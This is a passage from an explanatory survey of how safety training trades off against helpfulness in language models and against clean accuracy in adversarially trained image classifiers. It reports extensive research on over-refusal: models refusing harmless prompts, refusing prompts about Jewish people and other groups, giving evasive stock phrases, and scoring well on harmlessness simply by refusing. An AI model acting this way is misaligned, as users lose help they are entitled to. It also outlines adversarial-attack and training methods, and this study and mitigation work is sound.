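Many early versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can probably score very well on harmful requests by replying "I can't answer that". It only has to recognise such requests, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The scores fit this explanation. The assistant scored near the top of the range in the crowdworkers' data on harmful prompts but still had room to improve on ordinary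 ones.

The way the researchers collected the data made things worse. Crowdworkers always picked the worse reply, so the assistant learned what to avoid but little about what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of the plan. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed this.

Some of the conflict came from the models' limits. Preference models trained on only one set of comparisons did worse than chance on the other, so the two goals did conflict. But larger preference models did better on both at once, possibly because they could better distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones.

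Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. Instead of using human labels for harm, they had a model draft a reply to a harmful prompt, criticise the draft according to a written principle and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The draft recommends an app, but the revision advises against hacking the wifi because that would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.

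The researchers trained a model on the rewritten replies. They then had a model choose the less harmful of two replies according to one of 16 principles, and combined those choices with human judgements of helpfulness for a further round of training.

The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it less harmful than the earlier assistants at a given level of helpfulness. Part of that advantage may come from a change in the test, because Bai and colleagues now told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the earlier assistants had learned from data that favoured evasion. With too much training, the new assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

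An assistant can explain its refusals without refusing less often. Constitutional AI mainly improved replies to requests that an assistant should refuse, and safe-completion training later took this further by scoring the safety of the answer itself. Finding out whether an assistant also refuses requests it should grant requires a different kind of test.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

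Ordinary prompts rarely trigger refusals, so researchers test models with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, a widely used test from 2023, has 250 of these, written by hand. Some use words with two meanings, such as a prompt that asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-2 refused to explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process". XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, many of them matched to the harmless ones, so a model can't do well on the whole test by refusing everything or answering everything.

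By 2024, some leading models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, therefore automated the writing of harder ones:

1. A model with few safety restrictions writes toxic prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrites each toxic prompt into five prompts that should be harmless but still sound dangerous. A prompt about killing a person, for example, can become a request to describe how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play.
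3. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten prompt is safe. If they reject one, it can still get in if an unrestricted model's answer to it turns out to be safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues put about 1,000 of them in a hard subset because several leading models had refused them. They also added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. From the voters' error rates, they estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts labeled harmless are actually toxic, so a model that refuses 1% of them is not clearly worse than one that refuses none.

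Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024. Models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The same pattern appeared between versions of a single product. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo refused 57% of the hard harmless prompts. The January 2024 version refused only 13%, but it also refused just 62% of the toxic ones. Google's Gemini changed in the opposite direction, with Gemini 1.5 Pro much safer than Gemini 1.0 Pro but refusing 88% of the hard harmless prompts, up from 10%.

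At least some models could have been much safer without refusing more harmless prompts, even though these results suggest that developers had to choose between safety and helpfulness. GPT-4-turbo and the later GPT-3.5-turbo both refused 13% of hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4-turbo was much safer.

### What the extra refusals buy

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no correlation between the two faults (−0.032 on OR-Bench). They also used XSTest and two tests about social groups, and collected over 7 million responses from open-weight models (models whose parameters are public). The table shows four of the models, with all figures in percent. The last column uses ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 social groups. About half of the statements are hateful.

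| Model | OR-Bench: harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench: harmful prompts answered unsafely | XSTest: harmless prompts refused | ToxiGen: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 3.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 | 17.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 1.56 | 50.04 |

Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. On XSTest it refused under 2% of harmless prompts, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the excessive refusals.

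The audit and OR-Bench reach such different correlations partly because they measure safety differently. Cui and colleagues measure it by how often a model refuses toxic prompts, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both safety and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas count unsafe answers, so a model can do well on their measure without refusing, for example by correcting a hateful premise. The two studies also tested different models, and Cui and colleagues calculated their correlation on the hard subset.

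Al Hasan and Biswas call the near-zero correlation their most fundamental result, but it depends heavily on Airavata-7B. Without that model, the rates in their appendix give a correlation of about −0.38, so models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to give somewhat fewer unsafe answers. With about 20 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. Either way, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that the two faults are independent.

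Comparing individual models gives better evidence. The audit used about 80,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, of which Llama-3-8B refused roughly 8,900 and Qwen-2.5-7B roughly 640. On the benchmark's only 655 toxic prompts, Llama gave about two unsafe answers (0.30%) and Qwen about one (0.16%). Llama refused about 8,300 more harmless prompts than Qwen without being measurably safer.

The appendix lists 22 models, one more than the stated 21, and 20 of them are dominated on OR-Bench. The exceptions are Mistral-7B, which refused 0.04% of harmless prompts but answered 13.79% of harmful ones unsafely, and Qwen-2.5-32B, whose rates were 0.17% and 0.00%. Some of the differences between models are too small to matter, given the errors in the labels, and a 32-billion-parameter model costs more to run than a 7-billion one. But several models refused between 5% and 11% of harmless prompts, far more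 than label errors can explain.

The audit's over-refusal rates are also more reliable than its harmful-compliance rates. The over-refusal rates from its two automatic judges correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, one judge rated 1.12% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, while the other rated 0.11% unsafe.

### Refusing harmless prompts about particular groups

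Over-refusal affects some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos. In one case, the prompt was a statement by someone proud of being Jewish, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. Safety training is presumably meant to protect these groups from abuse, but here it makes the model less useful to people who want to talk about their own lives.

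The extra refusals do not seem to protect the groups better, either. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.19% of the hateful prompts about Jewish people unsafely, almost the highest rate for any of the 13 groups, compared with 0.04% of those about Muslims. These differences amount to a handful of prompts per group, so they don't show that refusing more made protection worse.

Even neutral text can trigger refusals. BOLD, the audit's other test about social groups, uses sentence openings from Wikipedia on subjects such as professions, religions and gender. Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of them, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.03%.

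Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures clearly support this for Airavata-7B, but not for most of the other models. Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of hateful prompts about mental disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 0.05% of those prompts, compared with 0.59% of prompts about Jewish people.

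### Why correct labels do not prevent over-refusal

An obvious remedy is to train on borderline prompts, which are harmless but look risky, and pair them with helpful answers. This helps, but models trained this way still refuse some borderline prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining refusals to interference between training examples.

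For each example, training computes a *gradient*, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters the opposite way. All prompts share the same parameters, so learning to refuse one prompt also changes the responses to others. The effect is strongest on examples whose gradients point in a similar direction. Chen and colleagues argue that over-refusal arises as follows:

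1. Harmful prompts paired with refusals have similar gradients. In Llama-2-7B, ten directions account for 78% of the gradients' total squared size. For ordinary prompts with helpful answers, ten directions account for only 29%.
2. Because these gradients are similar, they add up during training, while more varied ones partly cancel out.
3. Their sum points more in the direction of refusing a borderline prompt than of answering it.
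4. Learning to refuse harmful prompts therefore also makes the model more inclined to refuse borderline ones. The correct labels on the borderline prompts have to work against this.

Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, which could by itself make the gradients similar. To check, the researchers paired ordinary prompts with the same set of refusals. The top ten directions then accounted for 57%, so the repeated wording explains only part of the similarity.

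They measure a model's inclination to refuse with the *refusal preference margin*, which compares how likely the model is to give a refusal and a helpful answer to the same prompt:

m(θ) = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

Here x is the prompt and θ is the model's parameters, which determine both probabilities. The margin is zero if the two responses are equally likely and about 0.69 if the refusal is twice as likely. A small training step on harmful examples raises the margin if the combined gradient from those examples overlaps more with the gradient for refusing x than with the gradient for answering it.

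Chen and colleagues used borderline prompts kept out of training to test a somewhat stricter condition, which guarantees a rise for small enough steps. The condition held for 70% to 84% of the prompts, depending on the model and the stage of training. However, the predicted changes in the margin correlated only moderately with the actual changes, at 0.24 to 0.37. The researchers don't claim this is the only cause of over-refusal.

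Ordinary training on correctly labelled examples moved Llama-2-7B from favouring refusals to favouring helpful answers on average, lowering its average margin from 0.215 to −0.093. But the model still refused many prompts. In Gemma-7B, the same training increased refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts from 38% to 42%, even though every borderline training example had a helpful answer.

Some over-refusal may also come from the model failing to use information it already has about the difference between borderline and harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the internal activity of Llama-2-7B, one layer at a time. The classifier's score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, peaked at 0.86 at layer 13 and fell to 0.68 by layer 29 of 32. The distinction is therefore weaker in the later layers, closer to where the model produces its response.

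### Whether one model can refuse less without becoming less safe

Llama and Qwen were trained differently, so comparing them cannot show whether Llama-3-8B's developer could have reduced the model's refusals without worsening its other fault. Finding out requires changing one model and measuring both faults again.

Crude safety changes usually make models refuse more harmless requests. When Cui and colleagues instructed four models to be both helpful and safe, all four refused more harmless prompts as well as more toxic ones. GPT-3.5-turbo refused around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral-large refused around 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones.

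Llama-3.1-8B, the next version of Llama-3-8B, suggests that a model can refuse far fewer harmless requests with only a small increase in harmful compliance. In the audit, refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell from 11.12% to 3.67%, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 0.46%, or about one more unsafe answer. Meta may have changed many things between the two versions, so this is not a controlled experiment.

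Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, changes how a model learns from borderline examples. It finds the ten main directions in the gradients from harmful examples, then removes the part of each borderline example's gradient that lies in those directions. It leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged, so the model still learns to refuse dangerous requests.

In those ten directions, a step that makes the helpful answer to a borderline prompt more likely usually raises the likelihood of the refusal even more. This held for 70% to 76% of the borderline prompts tested. Removing those directions from the gradient that trains the model to answer borderline prompts leaves the ones in which the helpful answer can gain on the refusal. GOAL also adds a loss term that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and borderline prompts apart.

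The researchers took models that had already received safety training and trained each one further on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline examples, with GOAL and, separately, with ordinary training. The table shows the average refusal rate over five tests of harmless prompts and the total number of unsafe answers to 616 harmful prompts from two safety tests.

| Model | Harmless refused: original | Harmless refused: ordinary training | Harmless refused: GOAL | Unsafe answers: original | Unsafe answers: ordinary training | Unsafe answers: GOAL |
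|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.0% | 16.0% | 10.3% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.3% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 5 | 4 | 4 |

For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B, GOAL greatly reduced refusals without increasing unsafe answers, and scores on tests of general ability fell by less than one point, if at all. Most of the original models' over-refusal on the refusal tests was therefore avoidable. Llama-2-7B's refusals fell by 29 points, but it gave six more unsafe answers than before, a small drawback by comparison. For both Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct labels, and GOAL added a smaller amount.

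Chen and colleagues also tried giving harmful examples less weight during training. For Llama-2-7B, halving that weight reduced refusals from 14.5% to 12.5% but increased unsafe answers from 15 to 77. Removing the shared directions, without GOAL's other component, reduced refusals to 12.6% and left unsafe answers at 15. A developer who had only adjusted the weight would have wrongly concluded that this model can't refuse less without becoming much less safe.

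A model could also reduce its refusals by giving useless answers. Three people who didn't know which method had produced each response checked Llama-2-7B's responses to 200 prompts. They found unwarranted refusals in 21.5% of responses after ordinary training and 10.0% after GOAL. The share of responses that were both correct and helpful rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, so most of the extra answers were useful.

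The borderline training examples came from three of the five tests of harmless prompts, which could have inflated the results. But refusals also fell on the other two tests. In Llama-2-13B, they went from 28% to 3% on one and from 32% to 11% on the other. A bigger concern is that the safety tests are easy for most of the models. Three of the four original models gave only about five unsafe answers to 616 prompts, so harder tests might reveal a loss of safety that these did not.

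Newer models have less room to improve. Qwen3-8B, the most recent of the four, refused 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 15.6% of OR-Bench's hard ones before further training. GOAL reduced these rates to 1.3% and 13.9%. Ordinary training did almost as well on the hard prompts, at 14.0%.

These rates don't describe the leading commercial models of late 2026, because Al Hasan and Biswas tested only open-weight models and the commercial models Cui and colleagues tested are at least two years old. The rates also overstate how often models refuse requests in everyday use, because the prompts are meant to provoke refusals. But the tests don't count requests that a company's filters block before the model can answer.

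## Robustness training that lowers ordinary accuracy

Training image classifiers to withstand attackers who alter pictures can cause them to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Similarly, a chatbot lets down honest users when it refuses harmless questions because of what a dishonest user might ask.

An attacker can make an ordinary classifier label a cat photo as a dog by changing every pixel very slightly. Such alterations are usually too small for people to notice. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit.

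Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. A useless model therefore fails a robust accuracy requirement, although it could pass a test of parity or harmlessness. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat never changes its answer under attack, but with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is only 10%. The risk is that a classifier reaches the required robust accuracy but loses more clean accuracy than it had to.

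### How adversarial training works

The usual method, *adversarial training*, finds the most damaging alteration of each training image and trains the classifier on the result. The aim is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, L the loss and E the average over images. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means no colour value changes by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

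Each round of training has three steps:

1. For every colour value in an image, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
2. Move each value a little in that direction, trim any change that exceeds ε, and repeat several times. This attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image.

The formula counts only the worst version of each image, so an obvious fix is to train on ordinary images as well. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues tried this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 79.57% and 41.93%. Compared with adversarial training, an even mix of ordinary and altered images raised clean accuracy by about five points,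 to 84.72%, but lowered robust accuracy by about four, to 37.56%.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the limit developers train for. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with several limits. All figures are percentages.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
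|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.09 | 8.94 | 0.00 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 79.28 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 78.61 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 75.82 | 43.10 |

The network trained for 8/255 is seven points less accurate on ordinary images than the network trained for 2/255. If real attackers can change colour values by only 2/255, it is also less accurate under attack, and its developers would have lost accuracy in both cases by preparing for a stronger attacker than they needed to.

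### An argument that the loss is necessary

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable, however well developers train a model. They describe an artificial task in which a classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has one strong feature, which indicates the correct class with probability p, and n weak features.

Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a small distance η to the correct side of zero. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all n of them is very reliable because its standard deviation is only 1/√n. If η is 3/√n, the average falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time.

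Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by 2η. This moves the mean of each weak feature from η on the correct side of zero to η on the wrong side, so their average points to the wrong class more than 99% of the time. With many weak features, η is tiny, so the shift is too small to flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier whose clean error rate is at most e then has

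robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p).

For example, if p = 0.95, the strong feature is misleading for 50 out of 1,000 inputs, while the weak features point to the correct class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so it must get at least 40 of these 50 right by following the weak features instead of the strong one.

The attacker then flips the weak features of the other 950 inputs. The classifier can't distinguish these from the 50 misleading inputs, but now the strong feature is correct. Because the classifier follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, it gets at most 190 of the 950 right. When the attacker also flips the weak features of the original 50, every feature points to the wrong class, and a classifier that made all 10 of its allowed mistakes on the misleading inputs gets all 50 wrong. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 190 out of 1,000,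 or 19%.

At 96% clean accuracy, the ceiling on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. In this task, a developer who wants 95% robust accuracy must therefore give up the last few points of clean accuracy. Collecting more data would not help, because the proof covers every classifier, including one built with complete knowledge of the task.

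To test whether real data fit this pattern, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the digit, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose relation to the digit fell below a certain strength. This is good evidence that robust classifiers give up weak features, but it doesn't show that classifying harder images requires those features. Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark, but they argue that current models may depend on weak features anyway.

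### Whether the classes in real images are far enough apart

The proof works only if an attacker can make an input from one class look like a natural input from the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that this is not true of common image collections. They measured the distance between the closest training images from different classes, where distance is the largest change to any one colour value needed to turn one image into the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

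| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In all four datasets, the classes are more than twice the attack limit apart. If every image is at least 2r from every image of another class, a classifier can correctly label any image altered by up to r by choosing the class that contains the nearest possible image. For example, an altered cat photo stays within r of the original and at least r from every dog photo. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit.

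In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the classes overlap because the weak features follow bell curves, which have no ends. The bound also applies only if the attacker can shift those features by the full distance between the two class centres.

However, applying the rule requires every possible cat photo, and a developer has only the ones in the training set. A new cat photo may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training photo of a dog than to any training photo of a cat. As with the lending rules that memorised past applicants, a perfect rule exists but nobody can use it on new cases. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples of the possible images. They also built example networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but leave open how to train such networks with existing methods.

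An altered image may also look like another class without matching any photo in it. Tsipras and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.125 to fool a robust classifier, and the results often looked to people like the wrong class, even though the closest images from different classes are 0.212 apart. Adversarial training with alterations this large would require the label "cat" for some pictures that now show a dog, so some loss of accuracy would be necessary. That is a good reason not to train for such large alterations, but 0.125 is four times the usual limit, so the result isn't evidence that the usual limit causes the same problem.

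### How correct training examples can make a model worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that robustness training can lower accuracy even when an available model is both accurate and robust. They construct cases in which a perfect model exists and every training example has the right answer, yet adding altered examples still makes the trained model less accurate.

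In one of their cases, with numbers added, the correct output equals the first input and the second input is irrelevant, so the right weights are 1 and 0. The model hasn't yet seen an example that involves either input, and its training method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, which are 0 and 0. Then it gets one example in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5.

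The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. In this example, the model's predictions get worse overall if the second input's variance in practice is more than three times the first's. This can happen even though the extra example was correct, because there were too few examples to determine both weights.

With enough varied examples, this problem disappears. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They also point out that people easily recognise the altered images, so an accurate and robust classifier does exist. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by noting that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use weak features that people ignore.

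More data does not always reduce the loss of accuracy. In tests by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it when there were many. They suggest that altered images act as useful extra data when data are scarce. The two sets of results can both be right, since they cover different datasets and attacks, but it is risky to assume that a larger dataset would remove the loss.

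Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence that the difficulty lies in handling new images. After adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 classifier was both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.84% of them correctly without an attack and about 93% under attack. On new images, these figures fell to 83.51% and 43.51%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise stresses the importance of the amount of training data for robust classifiers.

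Yang and colleagues then added *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training and often improves accuracy on new images. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%, so at least some of the original loss was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell by 0.44 points.

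### How much accuracy robust models lose

Researchers usually compare a new robust model with older robust models, which hides how much accuracy both have lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The leaderboard has four tracks, each with its own dataset and attack limit. One track limits the combined size of the changes to an image (the square root of the sum of their squares) instead of the change to each colour value. Accuracies are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

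| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary model | Mean gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, combined change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

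Bunzel matched 184 of the models to ordinary ones, but 94 of these matches are proxies, meaning models of a related design. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but 28 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are proxies.

At least one CIFAR-100 proxy looks wrong. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model is 75.13% accurate, 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy must be 95.34% accurate. Bunzel uses the same figure for the same design on CIFAR-10, which is much easier. A related design reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If other proxies have the same error, the average gap of 17.47 points is too large.

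Other features of the benchmark make the loss look too small. About a quarter of the robust models on the two 8/255 tracks were trained on extra data, and the ImageNet baselines use training recipes that have since been improved.

Adversarial training can lower a network's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images. In Hou and Liu's tests, adversarial training at 8/255 lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 11.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 19.8 on CIFAR-100. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, started with a larger network pretrained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 96.26% to 85.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.10% to 64.14% on CIFAR-100. Updating only 3.6% of the parameters saved memory but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to 82.55%.

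These losses are larger than the leaderboard averages, probably because many leaderboard models use better methods or more data than plain adversarial training. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Both figures are far higher than those of Hou and Liu's adversarially trained ResNet-18, even though the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that usually fools more classifiers than PGD. A developer with the resources to train the much larger network can avoid most of the smaller one's loss.

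Only two of the 184 matched models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Robustness training has therefore usually lowered clean accuracy. But the benchmark covers only models that researchers happened to submit, the latest from 2024, so it can't show how much of the loss is necessary.

### Ways to lose less

TRADES, one of the best-known alternatives to plain adversarial training, includes a separate loss term for ordinary images. Wang and Liu (2025) explain in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that it separates two kinds of failure: images the classifier gets wrong even before an attack, and images it gets right until an attacker alters them. A classifier with 85% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy fails on 15% of images in the first way and 40% in the second.

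The TRADES loss has a part for each:

loss on the ordinary image + β · (largest change in the classifier's output within the limit)

The penalty weight β sets how much stability under attack matters, and here again, setting it too high can lower accuracy needlessly. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Restricted ImageNet, β = 3 gave 90.75% clean accuracy and 82.28% robust accuracy. Raising β to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 88.92% and left robust accuracy about the same, at 82.13%.

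Two studies comparing TRADES with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 got opposite results. Yang and colleagues found that TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy, at 85.55% and 46.63% against 83.51% and 43.51%. Hou and Liu found that it had lower accuracy on both, at 81.92% and 41.50% against 84.07% and 43.10%. The studies used different training settings, and neither shows that TRADES is better or worse in general. Hou and Liu also cite earlier work in which plain adversarial training achieved a similar balance just by changing the limit used in training.

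Extra data help more reliably, and the additional images don't need human labels. In *robust self-training*, developers train an ordinary classifier on their labelled images and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones. They then train a robust classifier on both sets. The added images keep the robust classifier's predictions close to the ordinary one's on inputs where training with the altered examples alone would have led it to make errors.

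Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models and data without noise, adding unlabelled data to adversarial training removes all of the loss in clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that it removes most of the loss in a simple artificial problem. For neural networks on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. The unlabelled images seem to be essential. When Yang and colleagues tried a version without them, clean accuracy was only 0.36 points higher than with adversarial training, and robust accuracy was 1.76 points lower.

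Another approach is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so that the ordinary one contributes its accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, mixes the outputs of two such classifiers without training them further. Bunzel found that, of the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track, MixedNUTS came closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model, with 95.23% against 99.50%. The drawback is having to run two networks. Results also depend on how the outputs are combined. In Hou and Liu's tests, an ensemble with five times as many parameters as one ResNet-18 had 94.46% clean accuracy but only 20.13% robust accuracy at 8/255.

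Hou and Liu's own method makes one network work as several classifiers. The network takes the expected attack limit as an additional input, and a small added module rescales its internal signals to match. The training images are altered to many different degrees, and a large share are left unaltered. With the attack limit set to 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for plain adversarial training. Since both figures improved, at least 3.4 of the 11 points of clean accuracy lost under adversarial training were avoidable.

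Hou and Liu also report a clean accuracy of 93.85%, but only when the network is set for no attack, which lowers its robust accuracy at 8/255 to 11.68%. A classifier in use gets no signal showing which images an attacker has altered, so 87.44% is the fairer figure. The method also did badly on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where a larger network had a robust accuracy of 21.82% at 8/255, compared with 39.61% after adversarial training.

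*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific source of avoidable accuracy loss. Some training images are so close to the boundary between two classes that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength changes how the classifier labels them. Training on strongly altered versions of these images lowered clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. Weakening the alterations for only these images recovered some clean accuracy, while weakening them for all the other images instead made the classifier much less robust.

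Their method, RAAT, combines weaker alterations for these images with an extra loss term that makes the classifier's outputs change more smoothly between altered images. Adding it to one of the best existing methods raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are small, and a rival method from 2021 had higher clean accuracy (84.06%) but lower robust accuracy (49.82%), so a developer who cares more about ordinary images might still prefer it.

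## Safety training that erodes general ability

Safety training can also make a language model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with safety, such as maths, programming or translation. Researchers call this drop the *safety tax*. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters before safety training, θ is its parameters afterwards, and J is its average score on harmless reasoning tasks. A model that scores 70% before and 62% after has a tax of 8 percentage points. If its score rises, the tax is zero. The definition covers the whole drop, including any part that a better training method would have avoided.

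### The alignment tax

The older name for this loss of ability is *alignment tax*. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very simple alignment method for such a tax. Without changing the model's parameters, they put 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Small models got worse at tasks such as programming, presumably because the long text interfered with the task. Larger models did about as well with the added conversations as without them.

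Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Anthropic's early assistant on crowdworkers' judgements, which does change the model's parameters. Small models' general ability dropped sharply after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on language tests without worked examples, and as well as before on tests with a few.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked how a model with 3 billion parameters lost general ability during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As its replies scored higher on helpfulness and harmlessness, the model kept getting worse at French-to-English translation and reading comprehension. Its answers to common-sense questions improved at first, then got worse. Lin and colleagues treat this as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task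 overwrites what earlier training stored in the same parameters.

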